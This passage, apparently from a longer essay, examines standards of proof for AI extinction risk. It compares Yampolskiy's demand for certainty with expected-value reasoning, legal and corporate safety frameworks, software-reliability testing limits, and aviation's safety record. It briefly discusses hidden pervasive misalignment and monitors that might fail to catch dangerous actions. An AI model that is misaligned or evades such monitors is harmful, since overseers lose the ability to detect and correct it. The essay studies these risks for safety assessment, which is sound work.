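The first step is the certainty thesis, which we can grant. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps unless we add the premise that a risk with no second chance must be zero to be acceptable. This premise sets the risk limit $r$ to zero and the required confidence $c$ to one, which makes the confidence thesis no stronger than the certainty thesis. The added premise is therefore a judgement about what risk to accept and contains no new information about AI.

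Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, state this premise openly in an article for the magazine *Nautilus*. They write that when the stakes are so high, it is not acceptable to have "only probabilistic confidence". But they also accept that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs and in software, so no evidence about anything could meet their standard, which makes it in effect a ban. A ban may be the right policy, but it would apply to every such system regardless of what assessors found out about it.

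### From "not zero" to "not acceptable"

People often accept small risks that allow no second chance. Patients, for example, consent to operations that carry a small chance of death. But extinction would kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk, and would prevent all future generations. These are good reasons to require a far lower risk than a patient would accept.

They are not reasons for a limit of zero, because not building the system also carries some risk of extinction. Let $p_b$ be the probability of extinction if people build the system and $p_n$ the probability if they don't. Let $V$ be the loss from extinction and $B$ the other net benefits of building. On a simple expected-value comparison, building is better only if

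$$p_b - p_n < \frac{B}{V}$$

As $V$ grows, the increase in extinction risk that the benefits can justify shrinks towards zero, but it stays above zero for any finite $V$. If $V$ is infinite, no increase is acceptable. Even then, the probability of extinction is above zero with or without the system, and building it would be the better choice if it prevented more extinction risk than it caused, for example by helping to stop pandemics.

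People can also argue against building a system now without demanding certainty that it is safe. Suppose that building it today has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and that ten more years of research would reduce this to 1%. Suppose also that other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until the system is built and eliminates them. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 2%, so it is safer than building now. Hunt and Yampolskiy recommend a pause and see no hurry to develop superintelligence. This kind of comparison would support their recommendation better than a demand for zero risk.

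Yampolskiy also writes that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is true of the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but a decision made in advance has to rely on the probability of survival, which comes in degrees. He adds that society is unlikely to tolerate mistakes from a machine even if it makes them less often than people do. He may be right about public attitudes, but that does not show what level of risk is justified.

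Whether a failure would allow a second chance is disputed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures emerging along the way, as they have for earlier technologies. If he is right, people could survive many failures and learn from them, which would weaken the second step for those failures.

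### How extinction raises the required confidence

High stakes do make the required confidence much higher, though. Suppose that the evidence justifies confidence $c$ that the risk of extinction is at most $r$, and let $q$ be the probability of extinction if that bound is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{extinction}) \le r + (1-c)\,q$$

If $r$ is one in a million, $c$ is 99.9%, and the assessor knows nothing about $q$, the overall probability could be as high as about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the bound is wrong. To lower this to two in a million, the assessor needs either 99.9999% confidence in the bound or evidence that $q$ is no more than one in 1,000.

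For ordinary equipment, 95% or 99% confidence in safety may be enough, because people can survive and correct the harm if the safety claim is wrong. A decision-maker who wants a very low overall probability of extinction needs either confidence close to 100% in the main safety claim or a separate argument that the system would probably do no irreversible harm even if that claim were false. Starting from even odds, reaching 99.9999% confidence requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million. Most evidence is far weaker than that, but the requirement is finite, so whether assessors can meet it depends on their methods.

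### How risk accumulates

A small risk can also add up to a large one over a long enough time. This gives Yampolskiy a better argument than the demand for zero risk, because it applies even to someone who would accept a small total risk. According to Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his reasoning on the podcast, he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and said it would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. Hunt and Yampolskiy likewise argue that people must count the risk in every decade of a future that could last billions of years.

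If the risk in year $k$, given survival until then, is $p_k$, the total risk over $n$ years is

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)$$

When the yearly risk is a constant $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^n$. The total over a century depends heavily on the size of the yearly risk and on whether it falls:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1%, constant | about 63% |
| 0.1%, constant | about 10% |
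| One in a million, constant | about 0.01% |
| 1% in the first year, then 1% divided by the number of the year | about 5% |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's risk | about 2% |

If the yearly risk of extinction starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of extinction never exceeds 2%, because 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%. A risk that falls very slowly can therefore still make extinction nearly certain in the long run. For example, if each year's risk is 1% divided by the number of the year, the yearly risks have an infinite sum, although the total chance of extinction is still only about 13% after a million years.

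The accumulation argument therefore also assumes that the yearly risk will not fall fast enough. Without that assumption, the same reasoning would apply equally to natural risks. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million per year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would almost certainly not survive for a billion years even if nobody ever built AI.

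The arithmetic also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the risk in other years, but much of the uncertainty about an AI system may be epistemic, meaning that assessors don't know whether the system is dangerous. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing extinction each year. The risk in the first year is 1%. Treating this as a constant yearly risk gives 63% over a century, but the true total cannot exceed 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the system will never cause extinction. If developers replace the system every year with a new one that is equally and independently likely to be dangerous, the risk accumulates as in the first row of the table.

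Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving, modify themselves and encounter malicious people, and each of these could keep the risk from falling. Some recent evidence supports him. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic argued that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 taking actions that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". In April, it judged the overall risk from a more capable model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and believed it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. By August it had raised its assessment again, to "low". These are verbal judgements about several models over half a year, so they don't establish a long-term trend, but they don't support the assumption that risk falls as the technology advances.

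The comparison with bug-free software is less persuasive. Most bugs in complex software never cause a serious accident, and designers can add other protections against the ones that could. A system could therefore contain bugs for a hundred years and still meet a strict limit on the risk of catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues list eight premises from Yampolskiy's reasoning. None of them gives a probability of catastrophe, and they support the conclusion that nobody can *guarantee* permanent safety.

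### The lack of an agreed limit

One reply to Yampolskiy is that there is no agreed limit for extinction risk, so he cannot show that a system with a small risk exceeds it. This is a fair objection to treating zero as the obvious standard. It applies equally to a developer who calls its system's risk acceptable, since the developer has no agreed limit to cite either.

The closest historical precedent comes from the American atomic bomb project, whose scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, later disputed this. Even if Buck's account is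 accurate, a few scientists applied that limit in secret, and nobody else had a say in it.

Suggested limits for AI vary enormously. One view in discussions among alignment researchers is that a risk of 1% to 5%, though still horrifying, could be worth taking in an emergency such as an impending war. That risk is thousands of times Compton's figure. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative objective of one in ten million per year is far stricter, but it concerns events that kill a thousand or more people, so it doesn't settle what the limit for extinction should be.

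Scaling their figure by the number of deaths doesn't produce a usable limit. Extinction would kill about eight million times as many people as an event with a thousand deaths, so the limit would be eight million times lower, or about one in 80 trillion per year. This is tens of millions of times below the natural extinction risk suggested by the lifespans of mammal species. A defender of this limit could reply that people choose to build AI but don't choose natural risks. Even so, a decision-maker who cares about the total risk would gain almost nothing by pushing one source so far below the others.

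A limit on risk also has to specify a period and what it covers. A limit of one in 10,000 per year allows a total risk of about 1% over a century if the risk stays constant. If the limit applies separately to each of ten systems whose risks are independent, it allows nearly 10%. A limit for each developer or each model could therefore permit much more risk than the public would accept from the whole industry.

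The choice of limit matters most when the risk is moderate or small. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one researcher's estimate. If the researcher is right, the risk exceeds every limit just mentioned, so nobody needs to choose between them. A dispute over whether the risk is 10% or one in a million is mainly about what will happen and what would cause it. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk on the podcast came primarily from differences over forecasts and causes, not values.

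### Yudkowsky and Soares: a large danger, not a missing proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, but they do not rely on the certainty thesis. On the book's website, they answer the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No".

They agree that a proof of real-world safety is probably impossible even in principle. Their example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. A valid proof based on the circuit diagram might show that no program can alter a protected memory cell, but that proof describes idealised transistors. In a real machine, a program can change the protected cell by rapidly switching the cells on either side of it, which causes electrical interference.

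Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a reason to reject a technology. They approve of "society taking justified risks" and doubt that mathematical proof would be worth getting even if it were possible. They object to superintelligence because they think it would probably kill everyone, and they compare it to a car heading for a cliff rather than a car with faulty seatbelts. They think developers would grow a system whose drives are only tangentially related to what its operators intend, and that such a project goes wrong by default.

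This position avoids the objections to Yampolskiy's third step. Someone who thinks disaster is likely can accept a limit of 5% and still refuse to build. But Yudkowsky and Soares have more to prove, because they must show that a superintelligence would probably have harmful aims and that its developers would fail to correct them. Part of their case is that it would be difficult to succeed on the first attempt.

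Their conclusion also depends on present methods. They predict disaster if people rush ahead "at this level of knowledge and ability", which leaves open whether better knowledge could change the answer. Yampolskiy quotes an older remark in which Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said he had always used the word in the second sense, whereas Yampolskiy aims to establish impossibility in the first.

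Yampolskiy also believes the danger is large. He and Hunt compare even "safer AI" to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". If the risk is that high, the system would fail any reasonable standard, so he doesn't need to demand 100% safety. His conclusion depends entirely on that demand if the risk is tiny.

### Standards in law

Legislators and courts have had to decide what counts as adequate even though philosophers disagree. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear licences depend on a finding that the use of nuclear material "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act doesn't define "adequate protection", so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to decide what level of protection is adequate.

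In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington held that nuclear plants can provide "adequate protection" while still posing some risk. It also held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when it sets the level of adequate protection, but may do so when it considers going beyond that level. Under the Commission's regulations, an operating licence requires "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976), the same court refused to interpret this as proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

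American nuclear law specifies both a safety claim and the confidence required in it, in words rather than numbers. "Adequate protection" describes the acceptable risk, and "reasonable assurance" describes how well the evidence must support the claim that protection is adequate. Engineers use more precise numerical targets for reactors, but meeting one of them is not the legal test.

California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed law on the most advanced AI models, used similar language in 2024. Some drafts required developers to write a safety protocol that, if followed, would provide "reasonable assurance" that their model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from certain weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. In August 2024, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". The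 legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The amendment changed the rule's subject as well as its strictness. Reasonable assurance concerns what the evidence supports, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaves. A developer could take every precaution a careful company would and still lack good evidence that its model is safe. If the confidence thesis is true, no developer could honestly offer reasonable assurance about a superhuman system, but some might still be able to show reasonable care. The final bill kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

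Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no equivalent requirement. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law does not specify how low the risk must be, so a developer can comply without showing that its model's risk is below any particular limit.

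The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers who sign it must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. These criteria normally use measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and developers must leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The code sets no common numerical limit, so each developer proposes and justifies its own criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both sets of rules by using "systemic risk" to include catastrophic risks under the Californian law.

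The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a stricter proposal in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Many people would have to be convinced, so a company's own experts could not meet this standard alone, however strong their evidence seemed to them. The standard does not require certainty, since scientists can reach a consensus about a claim that might be false. The statement does not define "safely", so scientists would also have to agree on how much risk the word allows.

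### Standards that developers set for themselves

Companies use similarly flexible words. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the higher "Critical" level, the same condition applies during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on concerns of this kind before it had a finished product. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It then kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". The pause shows that a company can treat missing evidence as a reason to stop, but not how much evidence would be enough to continue.

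OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, go further and state that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

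*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes the review process. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for flaws, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If an important safety alert goes unanswered for too long, training pauses automatically. These rules make it harder for a weak argument to pass unnoticed, but each reviewer still has to decide how much risk is too much.

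OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide checks. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before their systems exceed human abilities by more than agreed amounts. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Other claims are weaker. For example, if a model did have such hidden and pervasive misalignment, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Dividing the argument helps a reader to see which claims the conclusion depends on most. But people interpret words like "low" and "unlikely" very differently, and a reader cannot multiply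 or add them to check the overall conclusion.

A one-word risk rating also combines the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" and explained that the new wording reflects "increased uncertainty" after it learned of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks that its models are more dangerous or that it knows less about them. Stating the claim and the confidence separately could show whether Anthropic had raised its bound on the risk or become less confident in the old one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release a more powerful internal model that Anthropic's report covers.

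Outside reviewers have examined some of these judgements. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. In another review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. This conclusion is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, not an estimate of the risk.

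Anthropic has warned investors that its models might develop so quickly that it would be unable to put adequate safety measures in place. The company gave this warning before its planned stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

### Who has to make the case

Hunt and Yampolskiy want companies to prove that their products are safe before releasing them, so that the public doesn't have to prove them dangerous. This is a view about the burden of proof, which is separate from how much proof is enough: a company could bear the burden without having to achieve certainty. Existing and proposed standards divide the burden in different ways:

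| Standard | Who has to show what | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear licensing | The applicant has to show reasonable assurance of safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, subject to the courts |
| SB 1047, earlier drafts | The developer has to have a protocol that provides reasonable assurance | The developer at first, then a court if the state sues |
| SB 1047, final version | The state has to show that the developer broke its duties, such as reasonable care | A court |
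| SB 53 | The developer has to publish and follow its framework; the state has to show any violation | A court |
| EU code of practice | The developer has to justify its criteria and show that the risks meet them | The developer at first, then the EU's AI Office |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Those who want to build superintelligence have to persuade others that it is safe | Scientists and the public |
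| OpenAI's guidelines | The training team has to argue that the run is safe | Senior company leaders |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company has to argue that the risk is low | The company, with comments from outside reviewers |

In the last two rows, the company that makes the case also decides whether to accept it. Outside review can reduce this conflict of interest, but the terms of the review matter. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

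The burden of proof matters most when neither side can produce strong evidence. If the confidence thesis is true of a superhuman system, a rule modelled on nuclear licensing would keep the system from operating, because the applicant could not provide the required assurance. Under SB 53, the same lack of evidence would not by itself stop a developer that published its framework, followed it and described the risks honestly.

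## What testing and operating history can support

Under a rule modelled on nuclear licensing, approval depends on what the applicant's evidence can support. The most direct evidence of how often a system fails comes from running it and counting the failures. Two papers published in 1993 showed that no realistic amount of running can justify much confidence that a system meets the strictest requirements. Their results apply to ordinary software, such as aircraft controls, and limit how confident we can be, whereas the theorems about computation limit only what we can guarantee.

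### A billion failure-free hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft equipment fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

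Suppose that a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, which is the best result a test can give. Assume that it fails at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so its chance of surviving $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The assessor doesn't know $\lambda$ and has no prior knowledge of it, which Littlewood and Strigini represent by giving every possible rate equal weight. Bayes' rule then gives the following distribution of belief about $\lambda$ after the test:

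$$p(\lambda \mid t_0) = t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}$$

Averaging the chance of survival over this distribution gives the probability that the program survives a further $t$ hours:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\,e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t+t_0}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving another million. For a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, the assessor must first see it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take one copy of the program about 114,000 years.

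Under the same distribution, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $r$ after $t_0$ failure-free hours is $1-e^{-rt_0}$, so 95% confidence in a rate below one failure per billion hours requires about three billion failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that giving every failure rate equal weight is unrealistic, but the main problem is that a short test provides little evidence, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. A program that fails once in a billion hours and one that fails once in a million will both probably pass a 1,000-hour test, so a pass favours the better program by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001. The confidence thesis depends on this kind of limit on the strength of obtainable evidence, which here follows from simple arithmetic.

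Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to assuming that software fails at a constant rate. They describe a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next use. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, since some faults appear only after long use.

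Daniels and Tudor conclude that these statistics make software look more reliable than it is, and they would rely on evidence from its development instead. If they are right, failure-free hours support even less confidence than the formula suggests. But they would still have to show that good development leads to few accidents, which is also a claim about how often software fails.

### Removing bugs and adding spare versions

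At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the other 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing ten copies at once until one failed would take about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

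They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

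The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Assessors would have to measure how often the versions fail together, and measuring such a rare event takes as long as testing the whole system.

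### What has to come from prior belief

If a feasible test can hardly change an assessor's confidence, most of that confidence has to exist before the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to be 50% confident that a program will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. A failure-free test raises the assessor's confidence to 50% only if it was already 45.8%.

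Such a belief may be reasonable if there is evidence for it. One source is the record of the method that developers used to build the program. Suppose that all $n$ earlier products of that method met their requirements. If the assessor started with no idea how often the method succeeds, the probability that the next product will also meet its requirements is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes out of ten give the new product an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of succeeding too. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes. For an ultra-reliable product, "success" means meeting the billion-hour standard, so confirming even one success could take a very long time.

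Other branches of engineering have further grounds for strong prior beliefs, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that these usually offer less support for software:

- **Safety margins.** Engineers can build a beam to hold twice the expected load, and a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. A program can handle the inputs 8 and 10 correctly and fail on 9. It usually has no single measure of stress, so designers can't add a margin.
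- **Simple design.** Simplicity helps with software too, but people often choose software because they want complicated functions. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they knew of no such problems in 1993.
- **Small changes.** A manufacturer can improve the weakest part of a trusted machine and test that part. A small change to a program may introduce a new fault whose effects appear elsewhere. In some large systems, reliability stopped improving because each fix was as likely to do harm as good.
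- **Similar products.** A good record is relevant to a new product only if the two are sufficiently alike, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after a modest change in operating conditions from Ariane 4.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains why a program's past record may no longer be good evidence about it when people use it differently, even if the program itself hasn't changed. Software contains many sharp decision points, so a slight change in its inputs can completely change its behaviour.

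Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but not dramatically more. The shortage may be worse for AI. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, which makes operating experience even more important. AI developers may therefore have weaker grounds for prior belief even though they need it more.

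### How far the limits can move

These limits can change, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed in their 2011 review. Faster, cheaper computers had already moved some of them by letting developers run a program through far more simulated operation. With enough simulated hours, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking software recognises every failure. Errors in the safety argument also limit confidence.

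In Butler and Finelli's calculations, the testing time depends on how often the system receives inputs and how long each test takes. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing. A system with the same reliability requirement that received one input a month would need about 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli did not expect many real-time systems to benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

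Engineers can also design a system so that no single part needs extreme reliability. The Sizewell B reactor has a software-based protection system and a simpler hardware one, either of which can act in an emergency. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the software was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. After reviewing the whole plant, the regulators accepted one in 1,000 for the software, partly because they could rely more heavily on the hardware. Later tests supported the revised figure with high confidence.

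This is a valid way around the limit, but it requires a second system that can prevent harm when the first one fails. That system might be very hard to build for a superhuman AI.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because the conclusion depends so heavily on prior belief, an assessor who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience can get it badly wrong. Assessors seldom have grounds for assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. They may be able to defend only one statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion for the claim.

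Bishop and colleagues developed an early version. In their example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands, but says nothing else about its failure rate. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1.05%. After only 50 demands without failure, the worst-case chance falls to 0.057%, because a system that often fails would probably have failed by then.

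Even a short test can therefore greatly reduce the danger from the remaining doubt, although it cannot establish an extremely low failure rate. In this example, no number of successes brings the worst case below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, because the expert did not say how far below that the true rate might be.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a convenient prior can reduce the testing an assessor requires. Suppose an assessor considers every failure probability between zero and one equally likely. To be about 99% confident that a program will handle its next 46 demands, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst case within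 each range. For this claim and two others that also needed 4,602 demands, the number required rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and the ranges.

This method prevents an assessor from gaining confidence from unjustified assumptions, but it doesn't create new evidence. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is still often infeasible.

Even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the records leave out important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when a driverless car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Suppose it works without failure until the assessor reaches the required 95% confidence, then fails once.

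If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can calculate how many further successes would restore 95% confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, the worst-case confidence can drop to zero, and no number of later successes will raise it. This happens when the assessor's prior belief sets a minimum only for the overall failure rate. That belief leaves open the possibility that an acceptable monitor never fails in the way just observed, in which case the failure proves the monitor unacceptable. If the assessor has grounds to believe that even acceptable monitors sometimes fail in each way, a finite number of successes can restore confidence. An assessor with the less detailed log could therefore regain confidence too easily.

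### Software that may be perfect

A program can in principle be completely free of faults, because code doesn't wear out. In their review, Littlewood and Strigini recommended paying more attention to the *probability of perfection*, the probability that a program contains no fault that could ever make it fail. They argued that good development practices and proofs mainly support this kind of claim, because they aim to prevent or remove faults, and don't directly show that a program's failure rate is below some small number. The distinction matters most over long periods. If every use carries a small chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure grows with use, as with extinction risk, but the probability that the program contains a fault stays the same.

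Successful tests can raise the probability that a program is perfect, but only by ruling out faults that the tests would probably have revealed. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of being perfect and, if flawed, fails on average once in 1,000 uses. After 4,602 uses without a failure, the probability that it is perfect rises to about 92%. If the flawed version fails only once in a million uses, the same record leaves the probability at about 10%.

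Bev Littlewood and John Rushby used the idea to combine two safety channels. Channel A is complex and provides the system's normal functions. Channel B is very simple, and its only function is to bring the system to a safe state if A fails. Two flawed channels may fail on the same difficult inputs, but this can't happen if B is perfect. The chance that the system fails on a given demand is therefore at most the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B is imperfect.

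The assessor's estimates must also allow for a common cause of failure, such as a misunderstanding of what the system was supposed to do. If $C$ is the probability of such a cause, $P_A$ the estimated chance that A fails and $P_B$ the estimated chance that B is imperfect, the overall estimate is

$$C+(1-C)\,P_A P_B$$

If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are both one in 1,000 and $C$ is one in 100,000, the result is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$. Independent failures of both channels contribute only one in a million, so about 90% of the risk comes from the common cause.

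Large neural networks are unlikely to be perfect, but simpler safeguards around them may have a better chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a driverless car's emergency system could bring it to a safe stop without machine learning, so engineers could verify the system by conventional methods. This approach requires a safe state and a reliable way to detect when the main system has failed. A car can stop at the roadside, but it is less clear what a safe state would be for a superhuman AI that many people depend on, or whether a simple monitor could detect its dangerous actions.

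### How airliners became reliable

Aircraft seem to be a counterexample. Regulators approved airliners that depend on complex software without first seeing billions of failure-free hours, and those airliners later became extremely safe.

The approvals did not rest on a statistical demonstration. DO-178, the industry's guidance on aircraft software, sets out good development practice and does not require anyone to show a numerical failure rate. The current version states that available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini's unflattering summary of an earlier version was that a very low failure probability was necessary but impossible to prove, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

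In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017), a sociologist of technology, argues that the official calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle, even though they are accurate in practice. He attributes the accuracy mainly to experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for many millions of hours. Investigators study failures in detail, and manufacturers correct the causes. Confidence in a new airliner therefore comes largely from this service record, although the formal calculations get the credit.

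Many people died in crashes while aviation accumulated that record. According to Downer's *Book Review* of a study of airline safety, there were 51 fatal commercial aircraft accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At the same rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Operating experience has revealed weaknesses that calculations could miss. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' predictions are imperfect because they rely on redundancy, the use of spare components. On 24 June 1982, for example, a British Airways jumbo jet flew through volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The crew restarted enough of them to land safely, and the industry learned about a hazard that spare engines could not protect against.

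Downer's account is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's. They also thought that people might achieve extreme reliability without knowing it until the product had been used for a very long time. They count small changes and similar products among the sources of prior belief, and aviation has unusually many of both. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that aviation's practices do not transfer easily to other technologies. For example, there are far fewer nuclear reactors than airliners, and engineers have much less operating experience with reactors to learn from.

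Critics can fairly object that aviation's success is clear only in hindsight. An airliner's good record shows that it was reliable, but not that regulators had enough evidence to know this when they approved it. The objection is strongest for the first aircraft with a new kind of control system, and weaker for a later model that closely resembles its predecessors, because the designers already have a relevant record.

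Aviation could also learn from its failures only because society survived them. Even the worst crashes left investigators, manufacturers and passengers who could demand changes. Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a case in which a panel blew out of an airliner in flight and nobody died.

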